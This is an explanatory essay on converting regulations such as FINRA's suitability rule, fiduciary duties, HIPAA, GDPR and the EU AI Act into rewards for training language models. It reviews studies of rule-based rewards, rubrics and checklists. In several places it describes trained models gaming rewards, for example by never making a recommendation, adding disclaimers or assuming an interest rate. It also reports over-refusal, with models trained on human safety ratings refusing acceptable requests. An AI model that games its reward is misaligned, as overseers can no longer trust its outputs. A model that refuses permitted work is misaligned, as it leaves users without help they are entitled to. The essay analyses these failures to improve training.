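A panel of advisers can leave the daily reset out of a rubric because nobody on the panel knows about it. Regulators revise their rules over many years in response to complaints, court cases and public comment, and the rules bind even advisers who have never read them. But regulators write rules for people to interpret, and a training algorithm requires a numerical reward, so a developer has to break each rule into questions that code or a judge model can answer.

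### One duty taken apart

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the United States. Its rule *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. The broker must use reasonable diligence to learn nine kinds of fact about the customer: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The broker must also take into account anything else the customer mentions.

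FINRA's *Suitability*, an overview for firms, divides the duty into three. The broker must understand the product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors, and must believe that it suits this one. A series of recommended trades must also not be excessive as a whole, even if each trade would be suitable alone. For the retiree's question about the leveraged fund, a developer might turn the rule into these checks:

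| Part of the duty | Possible check | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer makes a recommendation | It encourages him to buy, sell or hold something | A judge model, with many borderline cases |
| The adviser knows the customer | The conversation contains each relevant fact, or the answer asks for it | A judge model |
| The adviser knows the product | The answer describes the daily reset and the risk of loss correctly | A judge model with the fund's documents |
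| The recommendation suits him | It fits his income, debts and need for cash | Professional judgement |
| The trades are not excessive | Total trading stays below a limit | Code, once someone has chosen the limit |

The first check, whether the reply is a recommendation, determines whether the others apply. FINRA declines to define "recommendation" and decides each case on its facts and circumstances. For example, a customer moving her retirement account might ask a call centre whether she can keep her investments at the same firm. FINRA would not generally treat a yes as a recommendation to hold them, because she asked whether she could keep them, not whether she should. A judge model that saw only the reply, "You can keep your funds where they are", could easily misclassify it as a recommendation. If the suitability checks apply only to recommendations, the model being trained can also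 pass them all by never making one.

FINRA's guidance treats the nine facts more flexibly than a checklist would. Asking the customer for them is usually diligent enough. If the customer won't disclose his other investments, the broker can't make assumptions about them but may still make a recommendation if the remaining facts support it. A firm may also skip a factor if it documents why that factor is irrelevant, such as age when the customer is a company. A reward that deducted a point for every missing fact would therefore be stricter than the rule, and it would train the model to ask every customer all nine questions. The same reward could be too lenient when a customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, because the broker may not be able to rely on the customer's answers alone, even if they cover all nine facts.

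Two other provisions are much easier to turn into checks. FINRA states in its supplementary material that brokers cannot disclaim their responsibilities under the rule. Also, documenting an unsuitable recommendation does not by itself make it suitable. The judge model should therefore not raise its suitability score for the words "this is not financial advice" or for a long justification. Otherwise the model being trained may learn to add both to bad recommendations.

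Rule 2111 binds FINRA's member firms and their staff, so most developers would be adopting its standard voluntarily. It may also be the wrong standard, because the rule does not cover recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission applies to brokers' recommendations to retail customers. A broker who advised the retiree would normally have to follow that regulation instead.

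### Bright lines and open standards

Some legal duties are clear-cut, such as meeting a filing deadline or giving a compulsory warning. Lawyers call these bright-line rules, and code can often check them. Other duties are open standards, such as acting in the client's interest. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) borrows a related distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that rules apply all or nothing while principles have weight. A gate corresponds to a rule in Dworkin's sense, and a weighted criterion corresponds to a principle.

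Fiduciary duties bind people such as trustees, lawyers and doctors, who hold power over someone who relies on their expertise. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the main duties, loyalty and care, are broad on purpose. A client and an adviser can't write a contract that covers every situation, so the law sets a general standard and lets a court apply it after the event. The court knows what happened to the client, but a reward has to be assigned to a model's answer before the client acts on it.

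Courts have also divided loyalty and care into narrower duties for each profession that are easier to check. Lawyers must avoid conflicts of interest and protect confidences, and doctors must obtain informed consent. For trustees, the duty of care became the prudent investor rule. An American court in 1830 told trustees to put regular income before speculative gains, but the modern rule follows portfolio theory, which judges an investment by its role in the whole portfolio. A developer could turn the modern rule into a criterion, such as whether the answer considers the client's other holdings, though deciding whether it considered them well would still take judgement.

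In *BiasMix-Finance*, Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) entirely replaced suitability with fixed numerical caps. They asked three language models to build portfolios from 16 exchange-traded funds for cautious, moderate and aggressive investors, with prompts that encouraged fads such as gold or small companies. For a cautious investor, the caps were 6% for annual volatility, 0.20% for average fees, 25% for holdings in any one fund and 30% for holdings in any one sector. To limit concentration, the sum of the portfolio's squared weights also had to be below 0.12. The models' first drafts broke at least one cap in 67% of tests, and in every test with a cautious investor. Code then replaced each failing portfolio with the nearest permitted one, so the system never broke a cap. The researchers did not train the models to do better.

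The caps are easy to check but only loosely related to suitability. Equal holdings in *n* funds have squared weights that add up to 1/*n*, so a cautious investor needs at least nine funds to pass. A single fund that holds thousands of government bonds would score 1 and fail, though an adviser might readily recommend it. Kukreja and colleagues describe the caps as heuristics, not any country's rules. If a pass-or-fail reward were based on them, every draft these models wrote for cautious investors would also score zero at first, which would give the models nothing to learn from. The distance to the nearest permitted portfolio would be a better training signal.

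### Why use rules at all

Benthall and Shekman explain that fiduciary law exists because clients can't check what their advisers tell them. A legal duty protects clients even when they are happy with a bad recommendation.

Rules also have public authority. Somebody has to decide how much risk an adviser may encourage a retiree to take, and when a clinic may share a patient's records. If a company's contractors decide this through their ratings, the public has no say and may never find out what they decided. Legislators answer to voters, and regulators publish proposals and take comments, as FINRA did in 2018 when it proposed changes to its rule on excessive trading. A panel of paid experts may know more about investments than the regulator, but it has no mandate to settle such questions for everyone. Public rules also still apply when the developer would earn more by ignoring them.

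Outsiders can audit a rule-based reward in a way they can't audit a reward model's parameters. If an answer scored badly, the developer can show which rule it broke, the judge model's verdict and how much that verdict affected the score. Outsiders can dispute any of these steps, and the developer can correct a faulty check without collecting thousands of new ratings.

Another advantage of written rules is consistency. Two clients in the same position should receive advice that meets the same standard, but human raters bring their own assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of OpenAI's annotators, when ranking answers about self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A rule could require any hotline number to work in the user's country, and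 the developer could apply it to every answer.

### Propositions and fitted weights

Mu and colleagues set out to turn a company's safety policy into a reward. Their example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It specified a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or a full answer for each kind of request.

They first broke the policy into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "provides some of what the user asked for". A judge model estimated the probability φ that each proposition was true. Other features combined these probabilities into the chance that an answer was ideal, less good or unacceptable. The total reward added all this to the score *R*<sub>rm</sub> from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

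$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The weights *w* were fitted, not chosen by hand. For each prompt, a model wrote four answers of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults and one answer with forbidden content. The policy's rules ranked them. For every pair in which the rules put answer *a* above answer *b*, the fitting procedure tried to reduce

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

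which is zero once *a* leads by at least one point. There were only about 20 weights for each kind of response, so a laptop could fit them in minutes.

For example, in the invented lay scores for the retiree's question, answer A, which recommends the fund, had 1.2, and answer B, which asks about his finances, had 0.4. A rule that ranks B above A starts with a loss of 1.8. Suppose the fitting gives the proposition "recommends a product before learning about the client's finances" a weight of −2. If the judge model is certain that this is true of A and false of B, A's score falls to −0.8 and the loss falls to zero. But if the judge gives it a probability of only 30% for A, A scores 0.6 and still ranks above B. As with a weighted rubric, a high enough score elsewhere can also outweigh the penalty. An unusually charming recommendation with a reward-model score of 3 would still score 1 after the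 full penalty and rank above B, so an absolute rule needs a gate.

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first used only helpfulness data, the second added safety ratings from annotators who had worked with similar policies for months, and the third used the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The test had 283 requests that the models should answer under the policy and 70 that they should refuse.

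| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest but refused about 15% of acceptable requests, against 3% for the model trained on rules. The rule-trained model has the higher combined score because that score weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts, the rule-trained model produced forbidden content in about 4% of its answers and the other model in under 0.2%. An outside classifier put the figures at 4.8% and 1.2%. If one forbidden answer does far more harm than one needless refusal, a developer could reasonably prefer the human ratings.

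Some of the over-refusal came from the choice of examples rather than from human judgement itself. In a first attempt, the model trained on human ratings refused every acceptable request in the test. The annotators had supplied too few low-ranked refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing could be wrong. Mu and colleagues had to repair the data before running the comparison. Their own method generates such examples automatically and also trains the model to imitate the ideal answers before the reward is used. The experiment therefore compares two ways of building training data as well as two rewards.

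The rules needed much less human work. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the judge model's instructions. But the judge had to be large. The smallest one they tried got 44% of the propositions right and the largest got 94%. Training with smaller judges left safety about the same but caused more refusals of acceptable requests. A small judge could therefore make an adviser overcautious without an obvious safety failure.

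### Comparing answers under written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI had used written principles two years earlier, but it left more of the interpretation to the model. A language model chose the better of two answers under a principle, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices. Mu and colleagues object that guidance such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. They also warn that a policy can lose detail when a developer turns it into preference pairs, so they used the judge model's verdicts directly as a reward.

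Anthropic explained that the model used one principle at a time, according to a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote. When principles conflict, the number of principles on each subject therefore weights that subject, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a patient describes a persistent headache, and the principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. Accuracy and referral favour answer A, while reducing anxiety favours answer B. If the model draws each principle equally often and applies it correctly, A wins two thirds of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding a second principle about reducing anxiety brings the gap to zero.

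### Rewarding verdicts about cases

*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from legislation instead of a company's policy. It used three laws: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the American health-privacy law HIPAA and the EU AI Act. The researchers gave a small model descriptions of cases and asked whether the relevant law permitted what had happened, prohibited it or did not apply. They first trained the model to imitate 5,080 examples of legal reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for any other.

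| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | EU AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.05% | 76.74% | 47.16% | 70.65% |
| After supervised training | 91.71% | 86.04% | 84.33% | 87.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19% | 88.37% | 84.33% | 88.29% |

The paper's main reported gain is 17.64 percentage points, of which the rule-based reward added only 0.93. The other 16.71 points came from imitation, and more than half of those came from another team's earlier training on science and mathematics.

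A single HIPAA test case accounts for 0.78 of the 0.93 points. Hu and colleagues kept a fifth of the 211 HIPAA cases for testing, and the two HIPAA scores correspond to 37 and 38 correct answers out of 43. That one extra correct answer has a large effect because the average gives each law equal weight. Accuracy on the AI Act did not change.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look because the mix of cases is uneven. About 78% of the GDPR cases were prohibited, so a model that always gave that verdict would score about 78% on a test with a similar mix. Only 19 of the HIPAA cases were prohibited, which leaves about four in the test, far too few to measure whether the model catches violations. The reward helped more on another test, which had 5,844 multiple-choice questions about details such as who had sent the information. Accuracy there rose from 71.75% to 75.33%, so the training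 may have improved how the model read the cases without improving its verdicts much.

A more basic limitation is that the reward depends only on the model's verdicts about other people's conduct, not on how the model itself handles personal data or what it recommends to users. A model could correctly judge that a clinic may not send an employee's test results to her employer, and later summarise the same results for a manager who asks. To train how the model responds to such requests, a developer would have to put it in the manager's conversation and score its reply.

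In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the cases closer to the use of AI systems. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to generate one permitted and one prohibited case for each provision of the EU AI Act and the GDPR. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on half of the cases, again by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, this time with GRPO. A correct verdict earned most of the reward, with a small bonus for using the required format, and a badly formatted answer earned nothing.

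On the AI Act cases, supervised training raised accuracy from 56.41% to 63.66%, and GRPO raised it to 66.86%. On the GDPR cases, supervised training raised accuracy from 65.42% to 75.69%, and GRPO raised it to 77.27%. GRPO therefore added 3.2 and 1.6 points, or about 27 and 8 test cases. These gains are firmer evidence for a rule-based reward than one HIPAA case, but random guessing would score 50% on these tests. A version of Context Reasoner scored only 57.24% and 62.85%, so skill at judging court cases did not carry over well to the invented ones.

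The verdicts used as correct answers are uncertain. When the researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on the cases it had written, it gave the intended verdict on only 59% of the AI Act cases. Judging a case is harder than inventing one to fit a verdict, so the intended verdicts could still be right. Three doctoral students rated samples of the cases highly for how well they fit the law, but no lawyer or court decided them. A model trained on these verdicts may be learning one language model's interpretation of the Act.

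### Detectors and tests

A model that judges compliance could still help train an adviser by serving as the judge model. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built such a model for Chinese finance. A language model extracted prohibited behaviours from 3,120 regulatory documents and grouped the behaviours into categories. Three senior experts then resolved overlaps and added categories the extraction had missed, which left 35 narrow categories under 11 broad ones. The researchers generated questions and answers for each category and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to detect violations.

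Experts also labelled a test set. They initially agreed on 86.9% of it, revised 108 labels after discussion and dropped 30 cases they could not agree on. FinGuard's F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, was 90.23 for users' questions and 85.43 for answers. The best general-purpose model scored 78.68 and 64.08. A reward for advice would have to judge answers, which are harder to judge than questions.

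Dou and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to improve the detection of risky questions. They did not extend it to answers, partly because they had no reliable source of correct labels for new ones. A developer who trained an adviser against FinGuard would face the same problem, because the adviser would keep producing new kinds of answer and would be rewarded for violations that the detector missed. Most of FinGuard's categories concern matters such as money laundering, lending fraud and data security, so an answer could avoid all of these and still recommend a fund that the retiree should not buy.

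*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. Language-model advisers talked to simulated investors, who then traded Chinese funds at historical prices from 2021 to 2026. A judge model checked the advisers' messages for compliance, accuracy and personalisation. An adviser that failed the compliance requirement received a total score of zero. Otherwise, its score combined the investors' results, the quality of the messages and the business value to the service.

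Scoring an adviser zero for misconduct works as a test because it prevents good returns from making up for the misconduct, but it would be a crude training reward. If a single breach were enough for a zero, an adviser that broke a rule in one message out of 1,000 on average would have only a 37% chance of scoring above zero over 1,000 messages. The zero would not identify the message at fault, so the penalty would have to apply to each message separately. A developer bound by a duty of loyalty would also have to justify rewarding business value, since the adviser could raise its score by serving the company instead of the client.

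Only two of these systems train an assistant on the quality of its own answers, and neither was designed for financial or medical advice.

| System | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule Based Rewards | An assistant's answers under a company policy | A trained assistant |
| Constitutional AI | An assistant's answers under general principles | A trained assistant |
| Context Reasoner | Verdicts on legal cases | A trained judge of cases |
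| Safety Compliance | Verdicts on invented cases | A trained judge of cases |
| FinGuard | Labels on financial questions and answers | A trained detector |
| ShiJianBench | Advisers' messages and simulated results | A test of existing advisers |
| BiasMix-Finance | Portfolios under numerical caps | Repaired portfolios |

### The judgement that rules leave open

Someone has to apply a rule, even when it is meant to replace personal opinion. Legal philosophers have long argued about how much freedom this gives a judge, and Buyl and colleagues ask the same question about annotators. They applied 21 principles from a public consultation project to two datasets of human preferences about safety. They used GPT-4o to label which answer in each pair, if either, each principle favoured.

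The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs, so the annotators had to decide which principle mattered more. On other pairs, no principle favoured either answer. Making principles more specific can reduce conflicts, but it leaves more pairs that no principle covers. Adding principles to cover those pairs is likely to create new conflicts.

On the remaining pairs, at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, so the choice should have been easy. The human annotators still chose against the principles on 28.9% of these pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because the annotators were not working from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. The figures do support the argument that asking people which answer is safer gives a different result from applying a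 written list.

Judge models also have discretion, and they use it differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the agreed principles on 9.3% of the pairs in the first dataset and DeepSeek-V3 on 15.6%. GPT-4o did so on only 0.65%, but its own judgements had also determined what the principles favoured. A developer who changes the judge model may therefore change the trained model's behaviour without changing the rules. Human judges also disagree, but courts can review their decisions and slowly build up precedents. A judge model's interpretation of a rule can affect millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

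### Conflicting duties and different countries

Sometimes the client's instructions conflict. The retiree might say that he wants high growth and can't afford to lose anything. FINRA expects a firm to clarify what such a customer intends and, if necessary, to reconcile the objectives. A reward that checks each objective separately would score an answer highly for claiming to satisfy both, so it needs a criterion that credits the answer for pointing out the conflict.

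Other conflicts are between people. A trust may have one beneficiary who needs income now and another who will inherit the capital. Benthall and Shekman explain that the duty of impartiality allows a trustee to treat them unequally, as long as self-interest or favouritism does not influence the balance. One answer doesn't show a judge model why an adviser favoured income, but a developer could look for a pattern across many answers, for example by checking whether the adviser's preferred balance shifts whenever the company sells one of the products involved.

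A rule-based reward also has to determine which rules apply. In half of the HIPAA cases in Context Reasoner, the correct verdict was that the law did not apply. Fiduciary duties differ between countries, and users may not say where they live. If the reward contains only American rules, the model will learn to apply them to everyone. A criterion that rewards asking for the user's country would help, but only on questions where the answer depends on it.

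### When the law changes

The EU AI Act shows how quickly a reward based on law can go out of date. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for systems built into certain regulated products. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The same law adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

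The Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A case written in 2025 might describe a company that runs such software in October 2026 without the required human oversight, and label this as prohibited. Because the duty has been postponed and does not yet apply on that date, a model trained on the old label would wrongly call the company's conduct illegal. A model trained before the new bans might also allow something that the law now forbids. Each rule in a reward therefore needs a start date, an end date if it has one, and a link to the cases and checks that depend on it.

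Written rules are still easier to update than human ratings. Mu and colleagues tested this with a reward model trained on outdated safety ratings, which had made the policy refuse too often. Adding the rule-based reward made the policy safer and reduced its needless refusals by 10%. But changing the reward does not change a policy that has already finished training. The developer has to train it again, or supply the current law with each question and check that the policy follows it rather than the old version it learned in training.

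## Training experiments that change only the reward

Mu and colleagues compared a model trained on human safety ratings with one trained on a rule-based reward, but the two models also learned from different examples, so the reward may explain only part of the difference between them. In a cleaner experiment, researchers train several copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of updates, changing only the reward. They then compare the copies on a measure that none of the rewards used.

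Few experiments fully meet that last condition. Suppose researchers train one copy of a model with a financial rubric and another with a judge model's overall impression, then test both with the same rubric and judge. The first copy has an advantage because it was trained on the test criteria. It may have learned that "this depends on your circumstances" gets credit as a question about the client's income, and the test would count that habit as better advice. A fairer test would use criteria from other people and a different judge model. An exam with fixed answers needs no judge model, but it measures knowledge rather than the quality of advice.

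Scores can also differ by chance. A policy samples its answers at random during training, so two copies trained with the same reward usually end up with different scores. A gap between the scores from two rewards is therefore weak evidence that the reward made a difference, unless it is larger than the gap between such repeats. Researchers often run each condition only once because training is expensive.

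### Question-specific criteria against a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o turned each question's reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger language model, into a rubric with about 7.5 criteria on average.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. GPT-4o wrote two essential criteria (apply the formula, and recommend about 150 mEq), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. In training, these types carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, for a total of 5.3 points. An answer that applies the formula correctly but recommends all 780 mEq would earn 1.7 of those points,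 a score of 0.32. Without a gate on the dose, that low score could still beat others in its group from answers that got both the dose and the formula wrong.

The experiment compared five rewards, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge model for all of them.

| Reward | What the judge model receives besides the question and answer | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | Nothing | One mark out of ten |
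| Reference score | The reference answer | One mark out of ten |
| Generic criteria | Four criteria used for every question, such as "concise" | Yes or no to each, equal weights |
| Weighted rubric | The question's own criteria | Yes or no to each, weighted sum |
| Whole rubric | The question's own criteria | One mark out of ten |

The whole-rubric reward gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, its policy scored up to 31% higher than the one trained on direct scores. This gain is relative, equivalent to a rise from, say, 24% to about 31% of the available points. The advantage over the reference score was small. Generic criteria did worse than question-specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues say this is because generic criteria miss what each question requires and how answers to it usually fail.

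Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so the test didn't reuse the training rubrics, but GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the test. The size of the gain also depended on which judge supplied the reward. In a separate comparison, training with the whole rubric beat training with the direct score by 2.6 percentage points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, by 4.7 with a seven-billion-parameter judge and by only 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

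In a parallel experiment on science questions, the whole-rubric policy scored up to 7% higher, again in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. This result depends much less on a judge's preferences, and it suggests that the policy had learned more than how to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini. But answering multiple-choice science questions is very different from advising a patient.

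### Physicians' criteria against generated ones

HealthBench allowed a more direct test because its prompts already have physicians' criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of the same model on about 3,500 of these prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the copies trained on criteria got their reward from the whole-rubric method.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct score | 23.9% |
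| Reference score | 31.7% |
| Generated criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Generated criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A copy that simply imitated the expert answers scored 20.4%, less than any of the copies trained with a reward.

Physicians' criteria scored 1.1 points lower than the generated ones, even though the test used criteria from the same project as the physicians', which should have given them an advantage. The gap is too small to support a ranking, since a run elsewhere in the paper that seems to follow the same recipe as the 35.9% one scored 1.3 points higher, at 37.2%, with no obvious change in the reward.

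Both copies were also trained using physicians' knowledge. Clinicians had vetted an ideal answer for 4,203 of HealthBench's 5,000 prompts, and the generated criteria drew on such answers. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using physicians' work, and it gives a developer some reason to ask physicians for good answers and let a model turn them into criteria. When OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the criteria, removing the reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points. When GPT-4o wrote them without reference answers, the score was higher, at 34.2%, though training used slightly more prompts. A more capable model may supply some of the knowledge that a reference answer would.

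Using only the rubric's essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important ones were useful. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to write useful pitfalls because this requires predicting the policy's most serious mistakes. In advice, much of the harm comes from things an answer should have avoided, such as the retiree's leveraged fund. Experts might therefore add the most by writing pitfalls, but the experiment did not test physicians' pitfalls on their own.

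### Checklists against learned preferences

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares criteria with a reward model trained on preferences, which Gunjal and colleagues did not do. The comparison used 130,000 everyday requests that people had sent to chatbots. The paper concerns general instructions, and no specialist wrote any of the criteria.

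A large Qwen model wrote each checklist using answers of varying quality from smaller models. It listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each requirement a weight from 0 to 100. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each request. The reward determined which answer was preferred, and the model was trained on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. The alternative rewards included two well-regarded reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same large Qwen model scoring each answer as a whole without a checklist.

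| Source of the preference | FollowBench, all requirements met | InFoBench, share of requirements met | AlpacaEval, wins adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4% | 78.1% | 36.2% |
| Judge model without a checklist | 70.3% | 76.1% | 33.4% |
| Skywork | 69.5% | 82.0% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM | 70.4% | 83.5% | 38.1% |
| Judge model with a checklist | 75.3% | 84.1% | 37.1% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two rows with the same judge model. Adding the checklist improved every score, so writing down the requirements helped even though the judge had no new knowledge. The comparison with Skywork and ArmoRM is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The checklist did best on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether an answer meets stated requirements, while Skywork did best on AlpacaEval, which records which of two answers a judge prefers overall. Each kind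 of reward was therefore strongest on tests that resemble it. The training examples also varied with the reward, because the researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference under each one.

The checklist scores used by Viswanathan and colleagues did poorly on safety, which is a concern for advice. In a standard test, they identified the better of two answers on 71.4% of the safety questions, against 93.0% for Skywork. The researchers say that the method is no substitute for safety training. Checklists drawn from the user's request can also fail to test whether an answer is accurate. One request asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the command of a fire-service incident. Its checklist required an explanation, a logical flow, several effects, no irrelevant material and concision. An answer could make false claims about dyspraxia and still meet all five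 requirements.

### When generated criteria reward the wrong answer

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between human-written and model-generated criteria than the HealthBench experiment did. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged two independent versions. Judge models then chose between the answers using either the human criteria or their own.

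| Judge model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven judge models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human criteria than with the judge's own. Generating more criteria did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per prompt but stayed below 59% with its own rubrics, however many it sampled or revised. Random guessing would score 50%.

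One prompt, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", is close to financial advice. The human criteria required an answer to notice that the interest rate was missing, ask for it, and not calculate from a guess. The generated criteria checked the arithmetic, so the answer that asked for the rate failed and one that assumed 3% passed. The assumed rate matters because a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year and to about 689,000 at 6%. The human criteria are debatable too. An adviser might reasonably show the result at several rates and then ask which is realistic, but a strict judge could mark that answer down for guessing.

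Zhang and colleagues chose unusually hard pairs, favouring cases where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or where judge models had reasoned badly. A judge's own criteria would probably do better on ordinary pairs. The judges also wrote their criteria from the prompt alone, whereas the best generated criteria in the HealthBench experiment drew on reference answers. Zhang and colleagues call their human criteria expert-annotated, but most of the prompts are general chat, programming and science, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a physician or a financial adviser would add.

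No policy was trained on these criteria either. Training averages over thousands of judgements, and a small model has many obvious faults to correct, so a rubric that misjudges difficult pairs could still improve it. The difficult pairs may matter more once the obvious faults are gone. A policy that always assumes 3% would keep earning full marks from the generated rubric, so it would not learn to ask.

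### Criteria on which several models agree

One possible remedy is to keep only the criteria that different models propose independently. In Zhu and colleagues' procedure, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. A fourth model removed errors, grouped criteria with the same meaning and kept a group only if all three models had contributed to it. Every rubric also included two general criteria, one for factual correctness and one for an appropriate response.

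The researchers then trained four copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 5,166 prompts, with the same seed and schedule, varying only the source of the criteria. They tested the models on HealthBench's harder questions, using physicians' criteria and a different judge model from the one in training. This makes the test more independent than the HealthBench tests in Gunjal and colleagues' work.

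| Source of the criteria | HealthBench-Hard | Average of five medical tests with fixed answers | Explicit instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 53.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.6 | 54.0 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 52.2 | 80.6 |
| All three in agreement | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |

The agreed criteria beat the best single source by 6.7 points on HealthBench-Hard. Zhu and colleagues also report a small gain on an average of six medical tests, which includes HealthBench-Hard, but the average of the other five fell slightly (middle column). The training seems to have taught the policy to include what physicians look for in a written answer without making it better at medical questions that have a right answer, so a higher HealthBench score is poor evidence that a model has learned more medicine. The training can still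 be valuable, since an adviser who knows about a danger but doesn't mention it is little help.

The cause of the fall from 87.3 to 45.3 in following explicit instructions is unclear. A later version of the method recovered most of it, reaching 74.7. This version added pairwise comparisons for groups in which all eight answers had the same reward, so that GRPO could still learn from them. The comparisons affected only 90 of 15,456 groups. They may have had such a large effect, as the researchers believe, and the advantage persisted across four checkpoints. But each condition had only one training run, so its checkpoints are not independent evidence. Repeating both versions with other seeds would show how much of the 30-point difference is due to chance.

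Changing how the judge counted errors gave a more general lesson. With yes-or-no verdicts, an answer that gives the wrong dose scores the same on the dose criterion as one that gives no dose. Guessing can therefore only help. Zhu and colleagues replaced these verdicts with +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. If a guess is right with probability *p*, its expected score is now

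$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

so guessing pays only when the policy is right more than half the time. A developer who wanted a more cautious adviser could set the penalty at 3 points, which would raise the threshold to 75%.

With the agreed criteria held fixed, this change raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, rose from 64.8% to 71.6%, still below the 76.4% measured before any training. Answers late in training were also shorter, averaging 4,738 tokens instead of 5,223. How the judge treats wrong claims can therefore matter about as much as who wrote the criteria.

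Two medical experts reviewed criteria for 17 questions without knowing their source. Each rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. Requiring agreement removes eccentric suggestions, but it can also remove a good one that only one model produced, and it doesn't catch mistakes that all three make. None of the four copies was trained with physician-written criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agreed criteria can replace them.

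Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, select criteria by how they score actual answers. They collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and compute for each criterion *c*

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

They delete a criterion if this difference is below −0.10, because they assume the stronger model should usually do better. A Qwen3.5-9B policy trained on the resulting rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the best competing generator. Both sets of rubrics were generated, so the result compares ways of generating criteria and doesn't show whether experts should write them.

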